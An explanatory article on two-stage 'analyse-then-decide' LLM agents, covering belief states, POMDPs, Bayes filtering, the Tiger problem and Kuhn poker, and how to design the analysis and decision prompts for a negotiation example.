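# Analyse-then-decide pipelines for LLM agents: does separating interpretation from action improve decisions?

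## What is an analyse-then-decide agent?

An analyse-then-decide agent is a system built on a large language model that first interprets incomplete information, then chooses an action based on that interpretation. For example, a poker agent of this kind estimates which cards its opponent is likely to hold before it considers whether to bet. The alternative is to ask the model for a move directly, in which case it may or may not interpret the information along the way. Researchers have built two-step agents for card games, word puzzles and simulated households, hoping that separating the steps leads to better decisions.

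### Agents, signals and beliefs

A large language model takes in text, called the prompt, and produces more text. Each time it does this is a model call. The prompt holds the instructions and any other information needed for the task. The model keeps no memory between calls, so a later call can use the results of an earlier one only if software copies them into its prompt.

An LLM agent is a large language model in a loop. It receives an observation, chooses an action, and then receives the result as its next observation. Anthropic's developer guide *Building effective agents* describes agents as "LLMs using tools based on environmental feedback in a loop". Ordinary code runs the loop by building each prompt, calling the model, reading the answer and carrying out the action. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer et al., 2026) calls this code the harness.

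*Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (Kumar, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) illustrates acting on incomplete information with a driver who is about to change lanes and does not know whether another car is in the blind spot. Whether a car is there is the hidden state, meaning the facts that determine how well an action turns out but that the agent cannot see. A signal is an observation that carries some information about the hidden state. The driver's mirror gives an ambiguous signal, because it looks empty both when the lane is clear and when a car is in the blind spot.

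Suppose a car was in the mirror ten seconds ago and has since vanished without overtaking. A sensible driver combines the two signals into a belief, which is a probability for each possible hidden state given the observations so far. Here the belief might be a 70% chance that the blind spot holds a car and a 30% chance that it is clear. The driver should then glance over the shoulder, which is an information-gathering action. The glance would still be worthwhile if the chance of a car were only 5%, because it takes almost no effort and could prevent a serious collision. The right action therefore depends on how much doubt remains as well as on which state is most likely, and an agent that has reduced its belief to "probably clear" no longer knows how much doubt remains.

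### Four ways to arrange the work

An engineer who wants a language model to handle the lane change can set it up in at least four ways.

| Arrangement | What happens before the car moves | Two-stage? |
|---|---|---|
| One call, immediate answer | The model reads the mirror reports and outputs an action | No |
| One call, reasoning first | The model writes out what the vanished car implies and then, in the same output, names an action | No, but close |
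| Two calls | The first call writes an assessment of the blind spot and names no action; the second call reads the assessment and picks one | Yes |
| Tracking program plus model | A conventional program computes the probability that the blind spot holds a car; the model reads the figure and picks an action | Yes |

In the two-stage designs, the analysis stage produces a handover, which is a piece of text or a set of numbers. The handover exists before the decision begins, and a person could read it, correct it or swap it for a better one. Only the decision stage chooses an action.

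The agent in *ABBEL* (Lidayan, Bjorner and colleagues, 2025) is a clear example of the two-call arrangement. At every step, the first call receives the previous written belief, the last action and its result, and must update the belief. Its prompt forbids any mention of future actions. The second call receives only the task instructions and the updated belief. In Wordle, where the player has six guesses to find a secret five-letter word, the first call uses the feedback on each letter to update the belief, and the second uses that belief to choose a guess.

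A tracking program can do the bookkeeping for the model. Kumar and colleagues tested this in ALFWorld, a text game in which an agent must find and move objects around a simulated house. Their program starts by giving every container an equal chance of holding the missing object. When the agent opens a cupboard and does not find the object, the program sets that cupboard's probability to zero and scales up the rest, so ten candidates at 10% each become nine at about 11%. The model can query the program for an object's location and receives the remaining places in order of probability. The separation is stricter in *Belief-State Engine* (Chattopadhayay and Halder, 2026), where the program gives the model the probabilities at every step and never shows it the raw record of actions and observations.

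Some agents are borderline cases. The forecasting agent in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) keeps an explicit probability and a summary of its evidence, which resembles an analysis stage. But the model produces the updated belief and the next action in a single output, with access to the entire history, so it never hands the belief over to a separate decision stage.

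Reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out extended reasoning before they answer, make it harder to distinguish two-stage agents from single-call ones. They became mainstream during 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). A reasoning model may carry out both stages in one call without being asked to. Lidayan and colleagues gave such models the full history of a game and found that they often began their reasoning by describing what they took to be true, before discussing the next move. When the models received both a written belief and the full history, they often rebuilt the belief from scratch, which makes a nominally two-stage agent behave rather like a single call.

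It is becoming harder to get a model to answer without reasoning first. Anthropic's documentation page *Adaptive thinking* explains that Claude can reason between tool calls, reviewing each result before choosing the next step. Anthropic's *Migration guide* adds that Claude Fable 5.1 rejects requests to switch this reasoning off, although the model may still skip it on a given turn. Experiments with 2023 models therefore often compared a two-stage agent with a single call that wrote no analysis, whereas a single call to a 2026 model produces its own analysis as it goes.

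### Where the design came from

Before 2022, researchers mostly studied reasoning and acting in language models as separate topics. Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, put both into one loop. At any step their agent could write a "thought" in place of an action. A thought changes nothing in the outside world; it only adds to the text that the model reads before its next move. To test the idea on ALFWorld, they gave PaLM-540B, a Google model of the time, a few example games complete with thoughts, and for comparison the same examples with the thoughts stripped out. The best of six prompts with thoughts solved 71% of the games, and the best without them solved 45%. Without thoughts, the model tended to lose track of the state of the house or failed to break its goal into smaller ones. (A later critique, *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*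 (2024), traced the gains to the close resemblance between the example games and the test games, and not to the interleaving.)

In the table's terms, ReAct is a series of one-call designs. Its thoughts mix interpretation, planning and common-sense recall in whatever order the model produces them. Later agents gave interpretation a separate step. In *Suspicion-Agent*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 play simple card games through a series of specialised prompts. GPT-4 used one prompt to turn the raw game data into readable text and another to assign probabilities, adding up to 100%, to the opponent's possible cards. With a further prompt, it used those probabilities to draw up several plans and estimate each plan's chance of winning. The researchers would have split the work further, but merged some steps to save money.

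By 2026, researchers were separating interpretation from action in training as well as in prompting. In *Agent-BRACE*, Singh, Khan and colleagues (2026) train two copies of one small model together for different jobs. One copy maintains a list of claims about the world, each with a certainty label ranging from "confirmed" to "unknown". The other uses that list, the goal and the latest observation to choose actions.

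A simpler example comes from ARC Prize, the organisation that runs ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small interactive games. Its *LLM Agents* page documents template agents for entrants. The standard template observes the game state and then chooses one of a handful of actions, with up to ten messages of conversation in context. A variant named Fast LLM sets DO_OBSERVATION to false and skips the observation step, which "trades accuracy for speed" according to the documentation. Both use gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, by default. Comparing them would be close to a minimal experiment, since the same model runs with and without an observation step. However, the documentation gives no scores, so the loss of accuracy is the designers' expectation rather than a measurement. A third template uses o4-mini, a reasoning model from 2025, and stores the reasoning alongside each action.

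### Hopes and worries

The split is appealing largely because each call has only one job. Anthropic's guide recommends chains of calls where a task divides cleanly, because each call then becomes "an easier task", though the whole chain takes longer. It also says that models generally do better when each consideration gets a separate call. This advice comes from Anthropic's work with customers, and the guide gives no figures for it. Kumar and colleagues make a similar argument about hidden information. They say that having a model keep track of its uncertainty while it also reasons about what to do is "likely a suboptimal division of responsibilities". They are right to include "likely", because a person who reads a hand of cards with a bet in mind may notice things that a detached analyst would miss, and the same may be true of a language model.

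People can also inspect what the analysis step hands to the deciding step. Chattopadhayay and Halder point out that the operator of their system can look up the full set of probabilities behind any decision, which helps with debugging and monitoring. Lidayan and colleagues read their agents' written beliefs and discovered that, in two question-and-answer games, Gemini 2.5 Pro was copying down every answer verbatim, while DeepSeek R1 kept a compact summary. Separating the steps also makes each one replaceable. Any language model can make the decisions in Chattopadhayay and Halder's design, and an experimenter can swap a model's own analysis for a perfect one to find out which step is causing the errors.

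However, the handover may leave out something the decision needs. Lidayan and colleagues measured this risk on five tasks by comparing agents that saw the complete history with agents that saw only the written belief. On the worst-affected tasks, success fell by up to 50% for DeepSeek V3, 58% for DeepSeek R1 and 17% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some beliefs omitted facts, and others contained mistakes, such as the false conclusion that a secret code could not repeat a character. Later steps inherited those mistakes because the prompt no longer contained the evidence that could have exposed them. The models corrected themselves when new feedback contradicted the belief, but by then they had wasted turns.

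The researchers also ran a version in which the model wrote down its belief and kept the full history. Where the losses were large, this version generally did better than the one with the belief alone, which suggests that the losses came mainly from removing the history rather than from writing down a belief. All three models date from 2024 and 2025, and the gap between the DeepSeek models and Gemini suggests that the size of the loss depends a good deal on how well a model summarises.

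Using two calls per step need not double the amount of reasoning. DeepSeek R1 produced 24% less reasoning per step with two calls than with the full history, while Gemini 2.5 Pro produced 48% more. The second call had less to work out because the first had already done part of what a single call would have done. But the calls have to run one after the other, and a driver in the middle of a lane change may not have time for both.

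### Two questions for the evidence

A two-stage agent can go wrong at either stage, and you can't tell which from its final score. A driver may wrongly feel sure that the lane is clear, pull out and be lucky. Another may correctly put the chance of a hidden car at 70% and pull out anyway. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) name these two faults in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* An observation-belief gap is a mismatch between the true hidden state and what the agent believes about it. A belief-action gap, which other researchers call a knowing-doing gap, is a mismatch between what the agent believes and what it does.

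*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) distinguishes another possibility, that the agent prefers the wrong outcome. A driver might judge the risk correctly but care more about saving ten seconds. Games with stated payoffs make this possibility easier to set aside because the rules specify which outcomes are better.

Experiments on these agents therefore need to establish whether the interpretation is right, given what the agent could observe, and whether the action follows from that interpretation. A good result on one does not guarantee a good result on the other.

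## When can interpretation be separated from action without losing anything?

Engineers working on robots and factory controllers answered this question decades before language models existed. A single agent with a correct model of its surroundings loses nothing by separating interpretation from action, provided that the analysis stage passes on its full belief about the current state. If that stage passes on only the most likely state, or if the model of the signals is wrong, the agent may choose a bad action. An opponent who adapts creates another problem, because the agent must then consider what its own actions reveal.

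### The standard model

The usual mathematical model of acting over time on incomplete information is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, introduce it with a robot finding its way around a large office building. The robot has a map, but it sometimes overshoots when it moves, and its sensors sometimes mistake a corridor for a corner. A POMDP describes a problem of this kind with six ingredients:

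- a set of states $S$, such as the places where the robot could be;
- a set of actions $A$;
- transition probabilities $T(s' \mid s, a)$, the chance that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$;
- rewards $R(s, a)$, the payoff for taking action $a$ in state $s$;
- a set of possible observations;
- observation probabilities $O(o \mid s', a)$, the chance of observing $o$ when action $a$ has led to state $s'$.

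"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the world got there. The agent tries to collect as much reward as it can over time, and later rewards usually count for slightly less than earlier ones.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The crudest policy goes straight from the latest observation to an action, so the robot would do the same thing in every corridor that looks alike. To do better, it needs memory. Kaelbling and colleagues therefore divide the controller into a state estimator, which updates the belief, and a policy, which turns the belief into an action. This is an analyse-then-decide agent with a conventional program at each stage.

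Almost anything the robot does both changes its situation and gives it information, and the model doesn't put information-gathering actions in a separate category. For example, stopping to ask for directions also delays the robot, and driving ahead and crashing also shows that it was in a dead end. The policy accounts for both effects at once.

### Updating a belief

The state estimator applies a rule called the Bayes filter after every action and observation. Let $b(s)$ be the probability that the agent currently gives to state $s$. The filter begins with a prediction, which works out where the action is likely to have led before the agent looks at the result:

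$$\bar b(s') = \sum_{s} T(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s)$$

It then makes a correction. It multiplies each predicted probability by the chance that the state would have produced the observation $o$, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

$$b'(s') = \frac{O(o \mid s', a)\,\bar b(s')}{\sum_{s''} O(o \mid s'', a)\,\bar b(s'')}$$

Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate the filter with a robot in a row of four squares. The third square is the goal, which the robot can detect on arrival, and the other three look identical. The robot starts in one of those three with equal probability. It tries to move east, which works 90% of the time and otherwise sends it west. If the end of the row blocks a move, it stays put. The prediction step gives a 33% chance that the robot is now on the goal. It doesn't detect the goal, so the correction step removes that possibility and rescales the rest to 10% for the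 first square, 45% for the second and 45% for the fourth. If the robot tries east again and still doesn't detect the goal, the fourth square rises to about 74%. Neither observation distinguishes between the three non-goal squares, but the belief still shifts towards the fourth because the filter also uses the robot's actions.

Both steps are necessary. Chattopadhayay and Halder, whose Belief-State Engine runs this filter for a language model, accidentally omitted the prediction step from the algorithm in an earlier version of their paper. They point out that this produces wrong beliefs whenever the hidden state can change.

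### Why the belief is enough

The central result dates back to *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I* (Åström, 1965). An agent that keeps a correct belief can discard its record of past actions and observations, because the record adds no information about the current state. In statistical terms, the belief is a sufficient statistic.

An action's expected payoff is the average of $R(s, a)$ over the possible states, weighted by the belief. The probability of each possible next observation also depends only on the belief and the action. After that observation, the Bayes filter computes the next belief from the current belief, the action and the observation, without using any earlier history. The same holds at every later step, so two histories that lead to the same belief have the same prospects.

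This lets an engineer treat the belief itself as the state of a new problem in which nothing relevant is hidden. The value of a belief, meaning the total reward that the best policy can expect from that point on, satisfies the Bellman equation:

$$V^*(b) = \max_{a}\Big[\sum_s b(s)\,R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_o P(o \mid b, a)\, V^*(b_{a,o})\Big]$$

Here $b_{a,o}$ is the updated belief after action $a$ and observation $o$, and $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards. The first sum is the immediate payoff, and the second is the value of what follows, including the value of better information. A policy that picks the maximising action at each belief performs as well as any policy that uses the entire history.

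### The Tiger problem

Kaelbling and colleagues use a small puzzle to show how a belief guides action. An agent faces two doors, with a tiger behind one and a prize behind the other. Opening the prize door earns a reward of 10, and opening the tiger's door brings a penalty of 100. The agent may also listen, for a penalty of 1, which correctly indicates which door hides the tiger 85% of the time.

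Suppose the agent listens once and hears the tiger on the left. It now believes there is an 85% chance that the tiger is there. Opening the right-hand door is worth 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5 on average, so the agent should leave it shut even though the tiger is probably behind the other door.

If the agent listens again and hears the tiger on the left a second time, the Bayes filter raises the probability that the tiger is there to 0.85² / (0.85² + 0.15²), or about 97%. Opening the right-hand door now has an expected reward of about +6.7. The expected reward for opening a door is $10p - 100(1-p)$, where $p$ is the agent's probability that the door is safe, and it breaks even at $p = 10/11$, or about 91%.

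| What the agent has heard | Most likely place for the tiger | Belief in "left" | Value of opening the right-hand door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Neither | 50% | −45 |
| Left | Left | 85% | −6.5 |
| Left, left, right | Left | 85% | −6.5 |
| Left, left | Left | 97% | +6.7 |
| Left, left, left | Left | 99.5% | +9.4 |

The agent that heard "left" and the agent that heard "left, left, right" have different histories but the same belief, so the same action is best for both. They can discard the details of their histories without loss. If the analysis stage instead passes on a point estimate, which is only the most likely hidden state, its output is "the tiger is on the left" in each of the last four rows of the table. The decision stage then cannot distinguish a door worth +6.7 from one worth −6.5, so it cannot determine whether to listen again. Kaelbling and colleagues write that the most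 probable state may be a reasonable basis for action in some cases but is "not sufficient in general".

The decision stage also has to plan ahead. If leaving carried no penalty, an agent that considered only one listen at a time would leave without listening. A single listen raises the belief only to 85%, which is too low to make opening worthwhile. Yet the plan of listening until one side leads by two is worth about +4, after subtracting the penalties for listening.

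The best time to open a door also depends on what happens afterwards. In the original puzzle, the game continues after a door opens, with the tiger placed at random again. With one move left, the agent should open a door once its belief passes 90%. This is slightly below break-even, because the only alternative is to listen, which lowers the payoff by 1 and can no longer help. With two moves left, it should always listen, even at 97%, because opening a door would reset the tiger and leave the agent with no information for its last move. When the game goes on indefinitely and later rewards count for less, the best rule is to listen until one side leads by two cues. If instead the game ends at the first opened door, and the only penalty for waiting is the 1 lost per listen, the agent should listen a third time after two agreeing cues, which raises the expected payoff from 6.7 to about 7.8.

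An agent following the lead-by-two rule only has to count how many more times it has heard the tiger on one side than on the other, without computing a probability. The full belief is always enough for the decision, but so is a shorter summary if it preserves every distinction the decision depends on. How short the summary can be varies with the problem. When Kaelbling and colleagues cut the accuracy of listening from 85% to 65%, the required lead rose from two to five, so the agent had to keep a longer count.

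### A split adds no information

The classical result shows that a good handover can be as useful as the full history. A handover made from the history can't be more useful than the history itself, at least to a perfect reasoner. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, set this out for language models that pass messages to one another. Let $Y$ be the correct answer, $C$ everything that a single model could read, and $M$ a message written from $C$. A theorem called the data processing inequality then gives

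$$I(Y;C) \ge I(Y;M)$$

where $I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another. There is also a direct way to see it. A model with the full context could always write the message for itself, throw the rest away and decide from the message. The best it can do with the full context is therefore at least as good. In the Tiger problem, handing over the belief makes the two sides equal, because nothing about the tiger's position gets lost.

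So if two stages beat one in an experiment, the single call must have used its information poorly, which is quite possible with language models. *PACE* (2026) lists two conditions for applying Tran and Kiela's bound in practice. Both designs must get the same total budget of reasoning tokens (the small units of text that a model reads and writes), and the single model's reasoning must not deteriorate as its context grows. A model that loses track of a long history fails the second condition, and a short, accurate belief could help it.

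Chattopadhayay and Halder identify another weakness, which is that a language model may respond differently to histories that lead to the same belief, because their text differs. For example, the cues "left" and "left, left, right" both lead to the belief "85% left". An ideal agent does the same thing after either, but a language model might not, perhaps because the latest cue in the second history pointed right. If the model's decision stage sees only "85% left", it receives the same input both times.

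Handing over only probabilities can lose information when there is more than one source to combine. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) found intrinsic limits to what such reports can carry between agents. In the Tiger problem, for example, two listeners might each report an 85% chance that the tiger is on the left. If they heard separate cues, the combined belief should be 97% and the right-hand door is worth opening. If they both heard the same cue, the belief should stay at 85% and the door should stay shut. The agent receiving the reports cannot tell which case applies from the two numbers alone. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* also found that language models can struggle to use a message even when it is complete, so a lossless handover does not guarantee a good decision.

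### When a best guess will do

In one important class of problems, acting on a point estimate loses nothing. *Stochastic Control Theory and Some of Its Industrial Applications* (Åström, 1975) describes controllers that hold a process steady against random disturbances, such as an autopilot keeping a ship on course. If the process responds in proportion to the controls, the disturbances are normally distributed, the penalty grows with the square of the error, and the controller has the right model of the process, then the best action is a fixed multiple of the controller's best estimate of the state. Engineers call this the separation theorem. Uncertainty about the ship's heading makes the outcome worse on average, but it does not change which way to turn the rudder or how far.

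The Tiger problem is different because its payoffs change abruptly. A small chance of error can make an otherwise good action a terrible one, and the agent can give up some reward to reduce that chance. The office robot has a further difficulty, because it may be nearly certain that it is in the north-east corner of either the fourth floor or the seventh. Averaging the two would place it on a floor where it almost certainly isn't.

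Even the ship's autopilot has to account for uncertainty when the ship's response to the rudder isn't known exactly. Åström compares a controller that treats its estimates of the response as exact with a "cautious" one that allows for error. In the cautious controller's formula, uncertainty about the strength of the response increases the denominator, so greater uncertainty generally leads to gentler steering.

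The practical drawback of full beliefs is their size. If ten objects could each be in any of ten cupboards, there are ten billion possible arrangements, and a full belief gives each one a probability. In 1975 Åström reported that nobody had yet solved a realistic problem with the general method, because the calculations were too large. Later programs make the calculations manageable by working with a sample of the possible beliefs or by simulating possible futures.

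A common shortcut is to keep a separate list of probabilities for each object, as Kumar and colleagues' program does for missing objects in their household game. The shortcut is harmless if the objects' positions are unrelated. But suppose the keys and the wallet are always together in one of two drawers. Separate lists give each item a 50% chance of being in each drawer, just as they would if the positions were unrelated. An agent that finds the keys would then have no more reason to look for the wallet in that drawer than in the other.

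### The model has to be right

The Bayes filter is only as good as the probabilities that go into it. Kaelbling and colleagues assume a "complete and correct model" of the world. The assumption matters because, as they note, once the belief becomes the state of the problem, the agent seems to earn rewards merely for believing that it is in a good position. This is harmless while the beliefs are accurate, since expected and actual rewards then agree on average, but with a faulty model the two diverge.

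Suppose the agent assumes that listening is 85% accurate when the true figure is 65%. After two agreeing cues, it computes a belief of 97% and opens the door, expecting to gain 6.7. The correct belief is about 78%, and opening the door loses 14.7 on average. The decision stage chose the right action for the belief it received.

For an LLM agent, the model often has to come from outside the task description. Kumar and colleagues wrote theirs by hand for each of the three games they studied, so that they could test whether access to a belief helps before tackling the harder problem of learning one. In the household game, for instance, they took the starting probabilities from the game's rules for placing objects. An agent that reads emails or negotiates a price has no such rules and must estimate how reliable each signal is.

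### Why poker is harder

Against an opponent, the reliability of a signal depends on the opponent's strategy. Kuhn poker, a game Harold Kuhn devised in 1950, is small enough to work through by hand. The deck holds a jack, a queen and a king. Two players each put one chip in the pot and receive one card, and the higher card wins unless someone folds. The first player may check (pass without betting) or bet one more chip. If the first player checks, the second may also check, which ends the betting, or bet one chip. A player facing a bet can call by matching it, or fold and lose the pot.

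Suppose the first player holds the queen and checks, and the second player bets. The second player was equally likely to be dealt the king or the jack. With the king, the second player should bet here. A bet with the jack is a bluff, since the jack can win only if the first player folds. Calling costs the first player one chip and could win the three already in the pot.

| How often the second player bluffs with the jack | Belief that the bet is a bluff | Gain from calling instead of folding |
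|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% | −1 |
| One time in three | 25% | 0 |
| Always | 50% | +1 |

The first player sees the same card and the same bet in every row. The bet's meaning depends on what the second player would have done with the other card, which the first player never sees. An analysis stage can't interpret the bet without some estimate of the second player's whole strategy.

The middle row comes from the game's Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing only their own. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) gives the full set of frequencies. After a check, the second player always bets with the king, never bets with the queen and bets with the jack one time in three. The first player then calls with the queen between one-third and two-thirds of the time, depending on which of several equilibria they are playing. The first player loses 1/18 of a chip per hand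 on average. *Human strategic decision making in parametrized games* (2021) notes that the game has no equilibrium without randomness.

If the second player holds the jack and the first player checks, checking back loses one chip for certain. Against an equilibrium opponent, a bluff wins one chip a third of the time and loses two chips otherwise, which also averages −1. A decision stage that looks for the action with the highest expected payoff under its belief (the best response) therefore finds a tie. It can't work out from its belief about the opponent's card or from the expected payoffs that it should bluff one time in three.

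But how often the second player bluffs matters a great deal. If the second player never bluffs, a first player who notices can check every hand, fold every queen to a bet and break even instead of losing 1/18 of a chip per hand. If the second player always bluffs, the first player can check every hand, call with every queen and win 1/6 of a chip per hand. The right bluffing frequency also depends on how the second player plays a different card, the king. A first player with a queen does equally well by calling or folding when the second player bluffs once for every three bets with a king, so a second player who bet only half of its kings would have to halve its bluffs too.

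None of this contradicts the classical result, which assumes that the chances of each outcome stay fixed whatever policy the agent adopts. An opponent who never adapts fits that assumption, because its habits are part of the environment. For example, against a player who always folds the queen, an agent holding the jack should always bluff rather than randomise. The difficulty arises when opponents learn or can predict the agent's strategy.

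### Public belief states

Game-playing programs solved this problem by enlarging the belief. *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2020) explains the idea with an imaginary card game. Each player is dealt one of 52 cards, which only a referee can see. On each turn, the player announces the probability of folding, calling or raising with each possible card. The referee then picks an action at random, using the probabilities announced for the player's actual card. Everyone hears the announcements and sees the action, so everyone can apply the Bayes filter to both players' cards and reach the same result.

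That shared result is a public belief state. It consists of what everyone has seen plus the probability that each player holds each card, which makes 104 probabilities in this example. It includes the player's own possible cards because a good strategy depends on what the opponent could infer about them. Instead of just choosing "raise", the player likewise chooses 156 probabilities, one for each of the three actions with each of the 52 cards. These include how often to bluff, which a program can then calculate.

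Brown and colleagues built ReBeL on this principle. It learns the value of public belief states by playing against itself, and uses those values to plan its moves. It played 7,500 hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em against Dong Kim, a leading professional. It won by an average of 0.165 big blinds per hand (the big blind is the larger of the two compulsory opening bets).

In a real game the opponent doesn't announce its strategy, so the program has to assume one. Brown and colleagues show how badly this can fail in a version of Rock-Paper-Scissors where the stakes double whenever someone plays Scissors. The equilibrium is to play Rock 40% of the time, Paper 40% and Scissors 20%. A program might calculate that its opponent plays Rock 40.01% of the time and Paper 39.99%, and respond by always choosing Paper. Its estimate is almost perfect, but an opponent who foresees the response can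 win every round by playing Scissors. ReBeL avoids this by stopping its calculation at a random point and acting on the strategies it has at that moment. Any one of these strategies may be far from the equilibrium, but their average is close to it.

Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2023), in *Abstracting Imperfect Information Away from Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, traced the problem to the announcements. An equilibrium of the game with announced strategies need not be an equilibrium of the original. In the Rock-Paper-Scissors example, a player who hears the opponent announce 40-40-20 loses nothing by always answering with Paper, since every answer earns zero on average. Without announcements, the opponent can exploit that habit. They proved that certain "regularised" equilibria carry over to the original game. Regularising typically means adding a small reward for keeping choices random, which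 breaks ties between equally good answers. The resulting strategies can come as close to a true equilibrium as the designer likes.

ReBeL's guarantees cover only two-player games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. The method also needs a probability for every private situation a player might be in. That is manageable for poker hands, but Brown and colleagues consider it unworkable for games such as Recon Chess, in which the players share very little knowledge of the position.

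## How is such an agent built, and what should the first stage pass on?

In theory, the decision stage needs only a full belief, but an agent's builder starts with messages and a model that writes prose. The builder must decide which component reads the messages, what it passes on, and which component acts on the result. These choices can matter a lot, as a small negotiation shows.

An agent is buying a used van, and the seller claims to have a rival offer. The agent can hold firm on its price or concede. Holding firm gains 10 points if the claim is a bluff and loses 40 if it is true, because the van then goes to the other buyer. Conceding scores 0. If $p$ is the probability of a bluff, holding firm is worth

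$$10p - 40(1-p) = 50p - 40$$

on average, so it pays only when $p$ is above 80%.

### Two sample prompts

The prompt for the analysis stage might read:

> Below are the advertisement, the seller's messages and recent prices for similar vans. The seller claims to have a rival offer. Give the probability that the claim is a bluff and the probability that it is true, adding up to 100%. List each piece of evidence that moved your estimate, and say which way. Do not recommend an action.

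The decision stage then receives the answer inside a prompt of its own:

> You are buying a van, and the seller claims to have a rival offer. An assessment of the claim follows. Holding firm scores +10 if the claim is a bluff and −40 if it is true. Conceding scores 0. Work out the expected score of each action from the probabilities in the assessment, then reply HOLD or CONCEDE.

Researchers use similar wording. Lidayan and colleagues ask for a belief that includes "all important new information you have gathered". Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, ask for a single probability and tell the model that it will be graded with a scoring rule. A report of $p$ scores $1-(1-p)^2$ if the event is true and $1-p^2$ if it is false, so an honest report gets the highest score on average.

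*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) describes three equivalent ways to write the same payoffs: a rule to act when the probability exceeds 33%, a statement that a missed case is twice as bad as a false alarm, and a bet at odds of 2 to 1. An agent that maximises its expected payoff should act the same way under all three. A builder can therefore check a decision prompt by rewording the payoffs and seeing whether the agent's actions change.

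### Who reads the signals?

The simplest arrangement uses the same model for both calls, as Lidayan and colleagues do. It needs no extra training, and a better model improves both stages. But both stages are probably prone to the same errors, so the decision stage may miss those errors in the analysis.

With separate models, a builder can train each for its own job. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) did this with six small open models in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*. In one case, a college must decide whether to offer support to a student who may drop out, where needless support costs 100 and a missed dropout costs 1,000. In some versions, the researchers replaced one cost with an irrelevant sentence, such as how many minutes the support takes. A model trained as a gate gave a probability and either named the missing cost or forwarded the case to a second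 model trained to choose. A single model trained on both jobs learned to spot missing costs but decided less well when nothing was missing. The pair had the best overall accuracy for five of the six models. This result supports specialised models more than it supports passing on an analysis, because the gate forwards the case without its probability.

Ordinary code can also extract the relevant facts when they form a short list. Vatsa and Eiers (2026) tested this in *Bellman Language Models* on simulated customers whose phones have one or more faults. Their program uses simple text patterns to identify what the problem is, whether it persists and which checks remain. It identified the kind of problem in 1,717 of 1,721 training conversations, and on 95.7% of turns it correctly judged whether the problem was fixed. The program sends messages that match no pattern to a language model. An AI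 coding agent wrote 300 to 1,250 lines of code for each type of task, so this approach now takes much less human labour than it once did.

Code can't detect whether a van seller is bluffing by matching text patterns, but it can still do part of the work. The language model judges how well each message fits a bluff, and the program combines those judgements using the Bayes filter. For tasks with few past records, Vatsa and Eiers suggest a related mixture that starts with the language model's estimates and gradually corrects them with real counts.

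### Should the analysis stage know the payoffs?

Suppose the analysis stage doesn't have them. It reports that the seller has named no buyer, given no figure and advertised the van for two months, and it puts the chance of a bluff at 90%. Holding firm is then worth +5, so the decision stage holds firm.

The seller had also mentioned that the other buyer needs an answer by noon on Friday. The analysis stage took this for a scheduling detail and left it out. Suppose that 60% of sellers with a real offer mention such a deadline, but only 10% of bluffers do. The probability of a bluff should then fall to

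$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.6} = 60\%$$

and holding firm is worth −10. The decision stage did its sums correctly, but it never saw the deadline and couldn't have known that anything was missing.

If the analysis stage is given the payoffs, it can work out the 80% cut-off and check each detail against it. A belief of 90% means odds of 9 to 1, and 80% means 4 to 1, so any fact more than 2.25 times as likely under a real offer as under a bluff is enough to reverse the decision. The deadline is six times as likely. Without the payoffs, the analysis stage cannot tell that a fall from 90% to 75% changes the decision but a fall from 40% to 25% does not.

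But payoffs can also bias the analysis stage towards a particular action. *Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs* (2026), a theoretical paper on motivated reasoning, models wishful thinking by multiplying each state's probability by a weight that rises with its payoff, then rescaling. If the analysis stage favours holding firm and gives the bluff three times the weight of a real offer, an unbiased 60% probability of a bluff becomes 82%. The expected payoff of holding firm then appears to be +0.9 instead of −10.

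Caution can distort the report too. Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 85%, which makes holding firm worth +2.5. If the analysis stage reports 70% instead because of the possible loss of 40, the decision stage applies that loss to the lowered figure and gets −5. The agent then concedes when it should have held firm, because it counted the possible loss twice.

Yamin and colleagues found that payoffs shift the probabilities given by small models (2 to 12 billion parameters), even when the evidence is identical. They described 200 cases from 20 public datasets in prose and asked each model for a probability five times, without mentioning actions or payoffs. In a fresh conversation, they presented the same evidence with a decision attached and asked again. Training the models to keep their original estimates reduced the shift, including in subject areas the training didn't cover.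 The researchers describe the strongest models as "imperfect but fairly coherent", so payoffs may affect those models less.

Some designs take a middle course. Lidayan and colleagues give the analysis stage the rules of the game, and so its goal, but forbid it to discuss future moves. Huh and Mohapatra (2025), in *Grounding Natural Language for Multi-agent Decision-Making with Multi-agentic LLMs*, share more by giving every stage the rules and payoffs. The last stage also gets a list of allowed actions so that its answer is valid. For the van, it would be safer to record a probability first, then reveal the payoffs and ask only which facts could move the estimate across 80%. This takes an extra model call, but anyone can then compare the estimates from before and after the payoffs were revealed.

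### Label, ranking, prose or probabilities?

The deadline also shows what different handovers preserve. Suppose that the analysis stage has now taken it into account.

| Form of handover | At 90% | At 60% | Can the decision stage tell that the answer has changed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | "Bluff" | "Bluff" | No |
| Ranking | Bluff, then real offer | Bluff, then real offer | No |
| Prose | "Very probably a bluff" | "Perhaps a bluff, but the deadline is a worry" | Probably |
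| Probabilities | 90% and 10% | 60% and 40% | Yes |

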